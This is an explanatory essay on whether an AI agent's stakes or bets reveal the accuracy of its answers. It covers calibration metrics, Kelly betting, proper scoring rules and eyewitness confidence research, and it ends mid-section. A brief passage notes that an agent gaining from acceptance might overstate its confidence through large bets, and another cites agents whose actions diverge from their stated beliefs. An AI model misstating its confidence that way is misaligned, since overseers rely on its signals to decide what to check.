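# Does an AI agent's willingness to commit resources reveal how likely it is to be right?

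## The question, and how a confidence signal is judged

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks with some independence, such as answering questions, writing code, and placing orders or trades. Some of its work is wrong, so the overseer, the person or system that receives the work, has to decide what to accept, check or reject. Checking everything would cancel most of the benefit of having an agent, so overseers look for a signal that separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. The usual signal is stated confidence, the percentage or phrase an agent gives when asked how sure it is. Another candidate is the agent's stake, which is whatever it chooses to risk or spend on the answer.

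Suppose an agent with a budget of 1,000 coins submits two answers and gives each a 90% chance of being right. It bets 400 coins on one and 5 on the other, at the same odds. Should the overseer trust the 400-coin answer more?

Most of us would say yes for a person, because people own their money, dislike losing it and size their bets at least partly by how sure they are. A language model may share none of these traits. If the agent had sized its bets by its stated confidence, the two bets would have been equal, so the difference between 400 and 5 came from something else. Perhaps the agent's processing picked up something about the first answer that the 90% figure left out, or perhaps the cause had no bearing on correctness, such as a recent win or a habit of betting round numbers.

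### What an agent can stake, and who loses it

The least consequential stake is play money that exists only in a prompt, the text a model receives as input. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) gave language models a million fictional coins and had them bet on whether other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. A failed bet lowers the balance shown in the next prompt, but nobody loses real money. When an agent trades with real money, whoever funded the account bears the loss, so the change may matter little to the agent.

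An agent can also accept a penalty for error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, wrote a scoring rule into the prompt, with one point for a right answer, a deduction for a wrong one and zero for declining to answer. The experimenters set the deduction, so the agent chooses only whether to risk it by answering. In a test the agent loses only points, but outside a test the person who acts on a wrong answer bears the loss. An agent takes a similar risk when it could pass a question to a human or a stronger model but goes ahead alone. It gives up the chance of correction, and the user bears the consequences of any mistake.

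Computing effort is harder to classify as a commitment. When an agent runs more steps or searches on an answer, whoever pays the computing bill bears the cost. But they pay the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, so the effort is more an expense than a bet, and heavy spending might mean only that the question was hard.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe rats that show higher confidence in a decision by waiting longer for a food reward. The rats give up their own time, whereas an AI agent's losses nearly always fall on someone else. Those losses affect the model itself only where developers train it on the results, so that lost bets change its later behaviour. Experimenters who pay human subjects for accuracy can assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026),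 in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider any such assumption hard to justify for language models, and a credible incentive hard to create in a simulation. An overseer therefore cannot work out what a stake means from what the agent stands to lose, and has to rely on a record of past stakes and how the answers turned out.

### Belief, truth and added information

Discussions of stakes often run together three questions:

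- Does the stake follow what the agent believes?
- Does it follow the truth?
- Does it add anything to the agent's stated confidence?

A yes to one of them settles neither of the others.

Belief is the hardest to measure because nobody observes it directly. Yamin and colleagues test whether a roughly rational decision maker who held the stated probability could have acted as the model did. Any such comparison requires the statement and the action to be separate. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that in ordinary question-answering tests, the stated belief and the scored answer share one channel, which leaves no independent action to compare with the belief. When researchers separate them, the stated belief and the action can diverge, a mismatch called the action-belief gap. The paper cites work that found this gap in prediction-market betting, software tool use and replies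 to users who challenge an answer.

An agent's stakes can match its beliefs and still be a poor guide to the truth, since an agent that is sure of its mistakes will bet heavily on them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports the related finding that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. An overseer who checked only that the models' words and actions agreed would have trusted their confidence too much.

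The example of the two answers at 90% raises the question of whether an agent's action adds information to its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues make this test precise. If the stated probability contained everything the agent's behaviour reflects about the outcome, anyone who knew that probability would learn nothing more about the outcome from the agent's action. If the action still helps predict the outcome, the agent must, in their phrase, "know more than they say". They fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the stated probability alone and another that also uses the action, then compare the two models' errors on cases held back from the fitting.

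Consistency and usefulness therefore conflict somewhat. If the odds and the budget are fixed (the Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, makes the stake depend on both), an agent whose stake is an exact function of its stated confidence is perfectly consistent. But its stakes add no information, because the overseer could have computed them from the percentages. A stake can add information only when it departs from the stated confidence, and many departures will be noise. So a model's bets may still be useful even if they contradict its stated confidence. And even if large bets are usually right, they may not be a better signal than the confidence the model states when asked.

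Even a crude stake might add information, because stated confidence is often coarse. A prompt reproduced in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten verbal classes, and the top one, "Almost certain", covers probabilities from 0.9 to 1.0. An answer with one chance in eleven of being wrong therefore gets the same label as an answer with one chance in a thousand. Kumaran found a more extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, where Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers.

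### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. When asked how sure it is, the model generates a stated confidence, such as "90%", by the same process that produced its answer. The token probabilities behind the answer are a separate signal. Anyone with access to the model's computations can read them, for instance by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question.

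When the options are longer than a letter, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities for each option, or averages them so that long options are not at a disadvantage. It then rescales the results to sum to one across the options and uses the chosen option's share as the confidence. Free-form answers pose a deeper problem because token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. A claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing, however sure the model is of the claim.

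Steyvers and Peters report that confidence read from token probabilities consistently separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. A stake might therefore be a better guide than stated confidence and still be a worse one than the token probabilities. For many widely used models, though, the overseer cannot see those probabilities, and the practical choice is between what the agent states and what it does.

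### Scoring ten answers

Whether a confidence signal is good depends on the measure used. Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five of its answers, four of which are right, and 60% to the other five, two of which are right.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, among answers given confidence p, the share of right answers should equal p, for every p from 0 to 1. The agent here is overconfident at both levels, since its 90% answers were right 80% of the time and its 60% answers 40% of the time. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such gaps into one number. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy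 in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With half the answers in each bin, that gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Zero would be perfect.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves along the scale. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs,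 the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71. Across four models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, Kumaran measured values between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence and between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities.

Brier (1950), a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81; the two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total over the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and an agent that always said 50% would get 0.25.

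The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a standard formula that separates the two. The score equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, plus a term for the unpredictability of the outcomes. For the ten answers, this is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240, which is 0.225 again. Most of the score comes from the agent being right six times in ten, and only a little comes from how it used its percentages.

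Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her confidence ranks the answers perfectly but is very badly calibrated. An agent that puts 60% on each of its ten answers, six of which are right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

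| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 90% on each right answer, 80% on each wrong one | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.262 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The flawless ranker has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, yet an overseer would surely prefer it, since a cut-off anywhere between 80% and 90% catches every mistake. The ECE figures are also less reliable than they look, because the measure depends heavily on the choice of bins, as Pavlovic (2025) stresses in *Understanding Model Calibration*. Putting all ten of the flawless ranker's answers into a single bin lowers its ECE from 0.38 to 0.26, even though the answers and percentages stay the same.

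Bad calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, showed that scores on an arbitrary scale can be converted to probabilities without losing discrimination, provided that higher scores go with higher probabilities and there are enough past cases with known outcomes. This conversion can't help an agent that always says 60%, because its scores don't distinguish the cases where it is right from those where it is wrong.

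A stake, such as a bet of 40,000 coins, is a score on an arbitrary scale, so someone must convert it into a probability before applying ECE or the Brier score. In Todasco's pilot, bets of at least that size were right about 99% of the time, and an overseer could use that percentage rather than the number of coins. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare signals measured in coins, minutes and percentages without conversion.

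Fleming and Lau caution, however, that AUROC shifts with performance on the task, and their methods assume questions of roughly constant difficulty. If a test mixes easy and hard sums, an agent that bets high on the easy ones and low on the hard ones will score well even if its bets don't indicate which hard ones it got wrong. An overseer who can already see which sums are easy learns little from those bets.

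A good AUROC for stakes also doesn't show that they add anything to stated confidence. With the first set of percentages, if the agent bets 100 coins on each answer it put at 90% and 10 coins on each it put at 60%, the stakes have the same AUROC as the percentages, 0.71, and the overseer learns nothing new. If it instead bets 100 coins only on the four right answers in the 90% group and 10 on everything else, the AUROC rises to 0.83, and the overseer can now tell the one mistake in that group from the four right answers, which the percentages alone didn't allow.

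## What a bet can reveal in theory

Philosophers have used bets to measure belief for about a century, but rarely bets like an AI agent's, in which the bettor decides how many coins to put on an answer. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the method independently in the late 1920s. Both treated probability as a person's degree of belief, so they needed a way to measure it.

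Ramsey concluded that the strength of a belief lies in how far a person will act on it, and that one can measure it by offering the person bets and finding the worst odds they would accept. He rejected judging a belief's strength by how strong it feels, because people feel very little about the things they take for granted. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of someone about to eat a slice of bread, who is very sure that it isn't poisonous but has no feeling of conviction about it.

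### The odds accepted and the amount bet

The procedure depends on one person choosing the betting rate and another then choosing the stake. In Gillies's version, which follows de Finetti, a psychologist wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that it will rain tomorrow. Mr B first names a rate q between 0 and 1. The psychologist then chooses a stake S, and Mr B pays her qS and receives S if it rains. She may also choose a negative S, which puts Mr B on the other side of the bet.

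If Mr B's real degree of belief is p and he names the rate q, he expects to gain (p − q)S. He therefore expects to lose if q is above p and S is positive, or if q is below p and S is negative. Since he doesn't know whether S will be positive or negative, his only safe choice is q = p. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who must price BP shares before learning whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

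Mr B reveals his belief only through the rate, because the psychologist picks the amount, which de Finetti called "an arbitrary sum". Gillies asks only that the amount be small relative to Mr B's wealth but large enough to make him think. When an AI agent bets on answers, someone else usually fixes the odds and the agent chooses the amount. The classic argument that bets reveal belief therefore doesn't apply to stake sizes. Inferring a belief from a stake also requires a theory of how the bettor chooses its size.

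The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several problems with even the original method. A person may refuse to bet, or may set a lower price for buying a bet than for selling it because no single number fits his opinion. He may also bet in a way meant to hide what he thinks. The bet can change the belief, as when a large bet on sleeping well tonight keeps someone awake. A dollar also matters more to a poor person than to Bill Gates, so the two may bet differently even if they hold the same belief. De Finetti's answer was to keep the sums small, but Ramsey had already objected that people can't be bothered about trifles.

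Berkovitz reports in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that in 1937 de Finetti thought it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probability. De Finetti later worried that money's value to a person may not be proportional to the amount, and that people may play strategically against the bookmaker. He moved to measuring belief with a penalty for inaccurate reports.

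### The Kelly rule

The best-known theory of stake sizes comes from telecommunications. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the public hears them. If the wire is perfect, he should bet everything each time. If it sometimes garbles the result, betting everything will sooner or later ruin him, so Kelly asked what share of his money he should bet to make it grow fastest in the long run.

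Take a contract that pays one coin if an answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, and call its price q, so that even odds mean q = 0.5. A bettor who believes the answer is right with probability p spends a share f of the bankroll on such contracts. Each coin buys 1/q of them. A win therefore multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of bets these factors multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and the average growth per bet is

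G = p log(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

G is largest where its slope in f is zero, which happens when

p(1 − q) ÷ (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p − q = f(1 − q), or

f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

The numerator is the edge, the gap between the bettor's probability p and the price q. The denominator is the largest edge possible at that price. If p is below q, the bettor puts nothing on the answer and may bet against it.

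A Kelly bettor's belief p can be calculated from the price q and the fraction f of its bankroll that it stakes: p = q + f(1 − q). A 20% stake corresponds to a belief of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36 at a price of 0.2, 0.60 at a price of 0.5, and 0.84 at a price of 0.8. The same stake can therefore come from a bettor who thinks the answer is probably wrong or from one who thinks it is very probably right, because the stake depends on how far the belief exceeds the price. A bettor who is 99% sure of an answer priced at 0.99 stakes nothing. This is awkward for an overseer, since the answers an agent is surest of may be the ones everybody else is sure of too, and the agent would bet little or nothing on them.

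When the price is fixed and known, the stake can show what the agent believes. The earlier agent with 1,000 coins gave two answers 90% each but bet 400 coins on one and 5 on the other. If both were priced at 0.833, a Kelly bettor would stake 400 coins on an answer it considered 90% likely to be right and 5 coins on one it considered about 83.4% likely. So if the agent follows the Kelly rule, its second bet is inconsistent with the 90% it stated.

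Kelly also found a case in which the bets don't depend on the price. If the prices of all the outcomes add up to one, the gambler can bet his whole bankroll by putting a share p on "right" and 1 − p on "wrong", whatever the odds. If q is the price of "right", he ends with p/q times his money if the answer is right and (1 − p)/(1 − q) times if it is wrong, the same as if he had staked (p − q)/(1 − q) on "right" and kept the rest. An overseer could use this by making the agent divide its entire budget between the two sides. A Kelly bettor's split matches its probabilities, so a 36 to 64 split means p = 0.36 at any price. This works only if the agent is a Kelly bettor, and an agent that can write the formula into a program may still size its own bets some other way.

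### The same stake from different bettors

If a bettor cares only about the average amount of money it will end up with, its stake reveals only whether its belief is above or below the price. Suppose it starts with a bankroll of 1, believes it will win with probability p, and stakes a share f at price q. Its average final bankroll is then 1 + f(p − q)/q. This rises steadily with f when p is above q, so the best stake is everything, and falls when p is below q, so the best stake is nothing. At even odds, a belief of 0.51 therefore produces the same bet as a belief of 0.99.

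Betting everything each time is a poor way to manage a bankroll. With a 60% chance of winning at even odds, ten all-in bets in a row multiply the average bankroll by about six, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%. Betting everything makes more sense when winnings can't be reinvested. Kelly's example is a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the best average return. An agent that gets a fresh budget with every question and is scored on its total winnings is in much the same position. It could be rational for such an agent to make all-or-nothing bets, and we could learn very little from them about how sure it was.

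Other bettors are more cautious than Kelly's. Economists often describe caution with a number γ, called constant relative risk aversion: the value of one more coin falls in proportion to wealth raised to the power γ. The bettor who maximises average money has γ = 0, and the Kelly bettor has γ = 1. At even odds a stake f leaves 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. The best stake balances the value of a coin in the two cases, each weighted by its probability:

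p(1 + f)^−γ = (1 − p)(1 − f)^−γ

which gives

p ÷ (1 − p) = ((1 + f) ÷ (1 − f))^γ

For a stake of half the bankroll, (1 + f)/(1 − f) is 1.5/0.5 = 3. If γ = 1, as for a Kelly bettor, the odds on the answer are 3 to 1, so p = 0.75. If γ = 2, they are 9 to 1, so p = 0.90. An overseer who sees the 50% stake but doesn't know γ can't tell which of these beliefs the agent holds. Seeing more stakes of the same kind doesn't help, because a Kelly bettor with less confident beliefs could have made every stake that the more cautious bettor makes. The overseer has to estimate γ separately, for example from bets on events with known chances, such as dice rolls.

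People who bet for a living also reduce their stakes for reasons other than a lower chance of winning. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on football betting, describes how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because his probabilities might be wrong. He also limited his bets because large ones would move the odds against him.

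Each row of the table shows the belief that a 200-coin stake would imply. The first row assumes a Kelly bettor with 1,000 coins at even odds, and each later row changes one assumption.

| What the overseer would have to know | Belief behind a stake of 200 coins |
|---|---|
| Kelly bettor, 1,000 coins, price 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Odds: the price is 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Bankroll: the bettor has only 400 coins | 0.75 |
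| Attitude to risk: γ = 2 | 0.69 |
| Attitude to risk: the bettor stakes half the Kelly amount | 0.70 |
| Other open bets: 200 of the 1,000 coins are already on the same answer | 0.70 |
| Limits: no bet may exceed 200 coins | 0.60 or more |
| Outside interest: the bettor loses 400 coins elsewhere if the answer is right | 0.50 |

In the last row, the bettor has no edge. It thinks the chance is even and bets 200 coins to reduce a possible loss, which leaves it with 800 coins either way. Similarly, a homeowner who buys insurance is betting that the house will burn down and pays well above what the real chance of a fire would justify, but this doesn't show that he expects one.

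Hedging can mislead even when all the bets are on the same event. Kelly showed that when the bookmaker takes a cut, a gambler using his procedure will sometimes place a bet that loses money on average. Say three outcomes have prices of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.40, which add up to more than one because of the bookmaker's cut, and the bettor believes their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Kelly's procedure puts 46% of the bankroll on the first outcome and 19% on the second, and keeps the rest. The bettor thinks the second outcome is slightly overpriced but bets on it because it pays when the larger bet on the first fails. An overseer who saw only the second bet would wrongly infer that the bettor expected it to make money on average.

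An agent can also have a stake in its answers beyond the bet itself. If it gains something when the overseer accepts its work, it has a reason to bet high regardless of how confident it is.

Several of these obstacles are fairly easy to remove in a test. An experimenter can fix the odds and the bankroll, settle each bet before offering the next, and allow bets up to the full bankroll. The bettor's attitude to risk is harder to control because the experimenter doesn't set it. In a language model, that attitude may not be stable, and if the model sizes one bet cautiously and the next boldly, no formula can recover its beliefs from the amounts it bets.

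### Payments that make honesty the best policy

An overseer can ask an agent for a probability and score the report, instead of interpreting a stake the agent chose freely. Most scoring formulas reward exaggeration. If an agent earns r points when its answer is right and 1 − r when it is wrong, where r is its reported probability, its average score is linear in r. An agent that thinks it is 60% likely to be right then does best to report 100%, for the same reason that the bettor who cares only about average money bets everything.

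A proper scoring rule is a formula under which the true probability earns the best average score. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and 1 − r² for a wrong one, which is one minus the Brier score. For an agent with belief p the average score is

p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and lowers the score otherwise, so honesty is best.

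The rule works because it amounts to a series of small bets at rising prices. Raising the report slightly from r adds a gain proportional to 1 − r if the answer is right and a loss proportional to r if it is wrong, which is the same as a small bet at price r. The agent expects to gain from these bets as long as the price is below its belief, and should stop when the price reaches its belief. Some prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, use the same idea. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes automated market makers, programs that quote a price and raise it as a trader buys. A trader in such a market does best to move the price to their own forecast, so the price at which they stop is their probability. The largest markets today, Kalshi and Polymarket, instead match buyers with sellers and let the trader pick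 any size, which brings back the problem of interpreting the size.

The proof assumes that the agent wants the highest average score. A cautious person paid in money would report probabilities closer to 50% so that the payment varies less. Economists avoided this problem by offering chances to win a fixed prize instead. Under the binarized scoring rule, the quadratic scoring formula sets the probability of winning a prize such as $8. The only possible results are $8 and nothing, so anyone who prefers the money wants the highest chance of winning it, however cautious they are.

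The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method also makes it best to report one's true belief. The person reports a probability r for an event, and a computer then draws a number x at random between 0 and 1. If x is above r, the person gets a lottery ticket that wins the prize with probability x. Otherwise they win the prize if the event happens. Someone who believes the event has probability p and reports less will sometimes get a ticket with a chance of winning below p, and someone who reports more will sometimes miss a ticket with a chance above p. The average chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2, which is highest when r equals p.

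All this holds for people who respond to incentives as the theory assumes. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* points out that economists usually judge such methods on that assumption, though real participants may not understand what is best for them. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the assumption with a task that had a known correct answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, for example eight in ten, that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, and then asked how likely the red urn was. The students only had to repeat the number. The experimenters told all of them that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8, and also showed one group exactly how each possible report would affect that chance.

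Students who saw the figures reported something other than the given number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who knew only that honesty paid. Only 15% of those who saw the figures were truthful in every round, compared with half of the other group. Most of the false reports were shifted towards 50%. A third group learned the figures gradually from the results of each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

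The payments may explain the false reports. If the true chance of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%, so the student is much better protected if the urn is blue and the overall chance falls only to 83%. A report of 0.5 wins 75% of the time whichever urn it is, and some students wrote afterwards that they had stuck to it for that reason. Yet the students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, false reports fell to 32.5%, still well above the rate among students who had never seen the figures.

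The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition and found, as in the original, that men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the payment figures. The difference in confidence disappeared among participants who saw them.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method seems to have the same problem. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the method's incentives also increased false reports, and attributed this to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such experiments and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. A proof that honesty is the best strategy is therefore weak evidence that people will be honest. There is no reason to expect it to be stronger evidence for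 a language model given the formula in its prompt, since it is unclear whether the prize motivates the model at all.

### When the belief itself is wrong

Even if all these difficulties were solved and the overseer could read an agent's probability exactly from its bets, the overseer would know only what the agent believes, not whether that belief is accurate.

Ramsey and de Finetti used bets to put one constraint on belief. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. If they price a home win at 0.4, a draw at 0.3 and "home win or draw" at 0.6, an opponent can buy the combined bet for 0.6, sell the two separate ones for 0.7, and keep 0.1 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they call beliefs that avoid it coherent. But coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia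 points out that someone could meet that requirement while being certain of an absurdity.

De Finetti used to have his students name betting rates on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The method measured everyone's beliefs in the same way, but Gillies writes that the porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football than anyone else.

A sincere mistake can cost a bettor most of the bankroll. A Kelly bettor who believes 0.75 at even odds stakes half the bankroll. If the real chance is 0.5, one win and one loss multiply the bankroll by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a typical run of ten bets, with five wins and five losses, leaves less than a quarter of the money. In the general formula given by Grady and colleagues, a Kelly bettor's growth rate equals the distance from the price to the truth minus the distance from the bettor's belief to the truth, where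 distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The bettor's money grows only if the belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

Gu and colleagues show why it is risky for an overseer to judge an agent's beliefs by its winnings. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives an event a 0.9 chance, the market price is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.6. The market is much closer to the truth, yet the forecaster makes an average of 0.1 on every contract it buys, because its forecast and the true chance are both above the price. If the forecaster sized its bets by the Kelly rule, it would stake 80% of its bankroll on each bet. Its average bankroll would grow by 16% per bet, but in a typical long run its bankroll would shrink by about a quarter per bet.

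A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market by one measure and still lose money. In another example from Gu and colleagues, three outcomes have true chances of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market puts them at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster puts them at 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market by squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. It is less accurate by the Kullback-Leibler measure, because it gave the most likely outcome only a 4% chance, and with Kelly bets it loses 28% of its bankroll on average. But the same forecast makes a profit on average if the forecaster buys or sells contracts in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price. Gu and colleagues derive this strategy from the quadratic rule.

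## Stated confidence and accuracy in eyewitnesses and experts

A bet may show what someone believes, but we can only learn how often confident people are right by checking their answers. Psychologists have done much of this checking with eyewitnesses, who pick a face from a police lineup and say how sure they are. A juror who hears the witness didn't see the crime and has to decide how far to trust the witness's confidence. An overseer is in a similar position with an agent's answer.

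Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than 70% of the 349 wrongful convictions that DNA tests overturned in the United States between 1989 and 2016, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017). The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined many of these cases and found that the mistaken witnesses had been highly confident at trial.

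### From weak correlations to calibration curves

In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime, such as a purse snatching, and later see a lineup of photographs. The lineup contains one suspect and several fillers, who are innocent people who look similar. In some lineups the suspect is the culprit, and in the rest the suspect is an innocent person who resembles the culprit. The volunteer picks someone or rejects the lineup, then rates their confidence in that decision.

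Several studies published in 1978 found that the correlation between eyewitnesses' confidence and their accuracy was only 0 to 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Courts took notice of such findings, and in 2005 Georgia's supreme court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors they could consider a witness's certainty. New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

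*Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy* (Sporer et al., 1995) combined 30 staged-crime studies and analyzed witnesses who chose someone from the lineup separately from those who rejected it. Among choosers, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.41, and in every study the correct choosers were more confident on average than the mistaken ones. Confidence was a much weaker guide to whether a rejection was correct. Choosers matter most to a court because a witness who picks nobody doesn't testify against anyone.

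Juslin, Olsson and Winman argued in 1996 that even 0.41 might understate the relationship, because perfectly calibrated witnesses can produce a low correlation between confidence and accuracy. If half the witnesses say 60% and are right 60% of the time, and the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time, the correlation is only about 0.22. If the two groups instead say 10% and 90%, and are right that often, it is 0.80. With perfect calibration, the correlation equals the standard deviation of the confidence ratings divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, so it is low whenever most witnesses feel about equally sure.

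The low correlation does mean that confidence is poor at separating right witnesses from wrong ones. In the 60% and 80% example, the AUROC is just 0.62. But a juror has one witness with one level of confidence, and wants to know how often witnesses that sure are right. A calibration curve shows this by plotting accuracy at each level of confidence. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses were asked to identify. Yet witnesses who picked someone with confidence of 20% or less were right 27% of the time, and those with confidence of 90% or more were right 85% of the time.

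Wixted and Wells also left out witnesses who picked a filler. The police already know that those witnesses are wrong, and nobody prosecutes a filler. If 85 of 100 confident choices are correct, and the other 15 come from fair six-person lineups without the culprit, those 15 spread evenly over six faces, and an average of 2.5 fall on the innocent suspect. About 85 of the 87.5 choices of a suspect, or 97%, are then right. The same calculation raises the accuracy of the least confident witnesses from 27% to 69%.

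Across 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale, suspect identifications made with confidence of 90 or more were right 97.1% of the time on average, and no experiment fell below 94%. At confidence of 20 or less, the average was 63.7%. The high accuracy of confident witnesses is partly due to the lineup's design, because most of their mistakes are picks of fillers, who are known to be innocent, and these don't count as suspect identifications. Without a similar safeguard, a confident person's accuracy is likely to be closer to 85%.

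### What makes a lineup fair

These figures come from what Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions, which they take from a 1998 white paper by psychologists who study the law:

- The lineup contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is a filler.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is.
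- The witness states a confidence level immediately after choosing.

If everyone in a lineup is a suspect, a witness who guesses will always pick someone the police can charge. An officer who knows who the suspect is can also give hints without meaning to. In an experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, some lineup administrators believed that the culprit was in a particular position, although he wasn't in the lineup. Witnesses who picked that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no expectation. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

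When the suspect stands out in a lineup, high confidence is a much weaker sign that the witness is right. Wetmore and colleagues compared fair and biased lineups in 2015. Witnesses who gave the top confidence rating of 7 were right every time in the fair lineups but 80% of the time in the biased ones. In another experiment, the "innocent suspect" was the culprit's photograph with slightly altered hair, skin, nose and face shape, and confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time.

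Such likenesses occur in real cases, often because suspects are chosen for their resemblance to the culprit. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. He had become a suspect because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help, so the victim's recognition of him added little independent evidence.

Fair lineups don't guarantee that confident witnesses will be as accurate as usual either. In an experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, confident witnesses who saw fair lineups were right about 86% of the time. This was well below the average in other studies, and Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for the difference.

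### Real witnesses in Houston

In real police cases, unlike staged crimes, researchers don't know for certain who is guilty. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, therefore used the fillers, the people in a lineup who are known to be innocent, to estimate how many suspects the witnesses had wrongly identified. In 2013, officers in the Houston police's robbery division who didn't know which person was the suspect showed witnesses 348 six-person photo lineups. Witnesses chose the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. Those who chose someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low.

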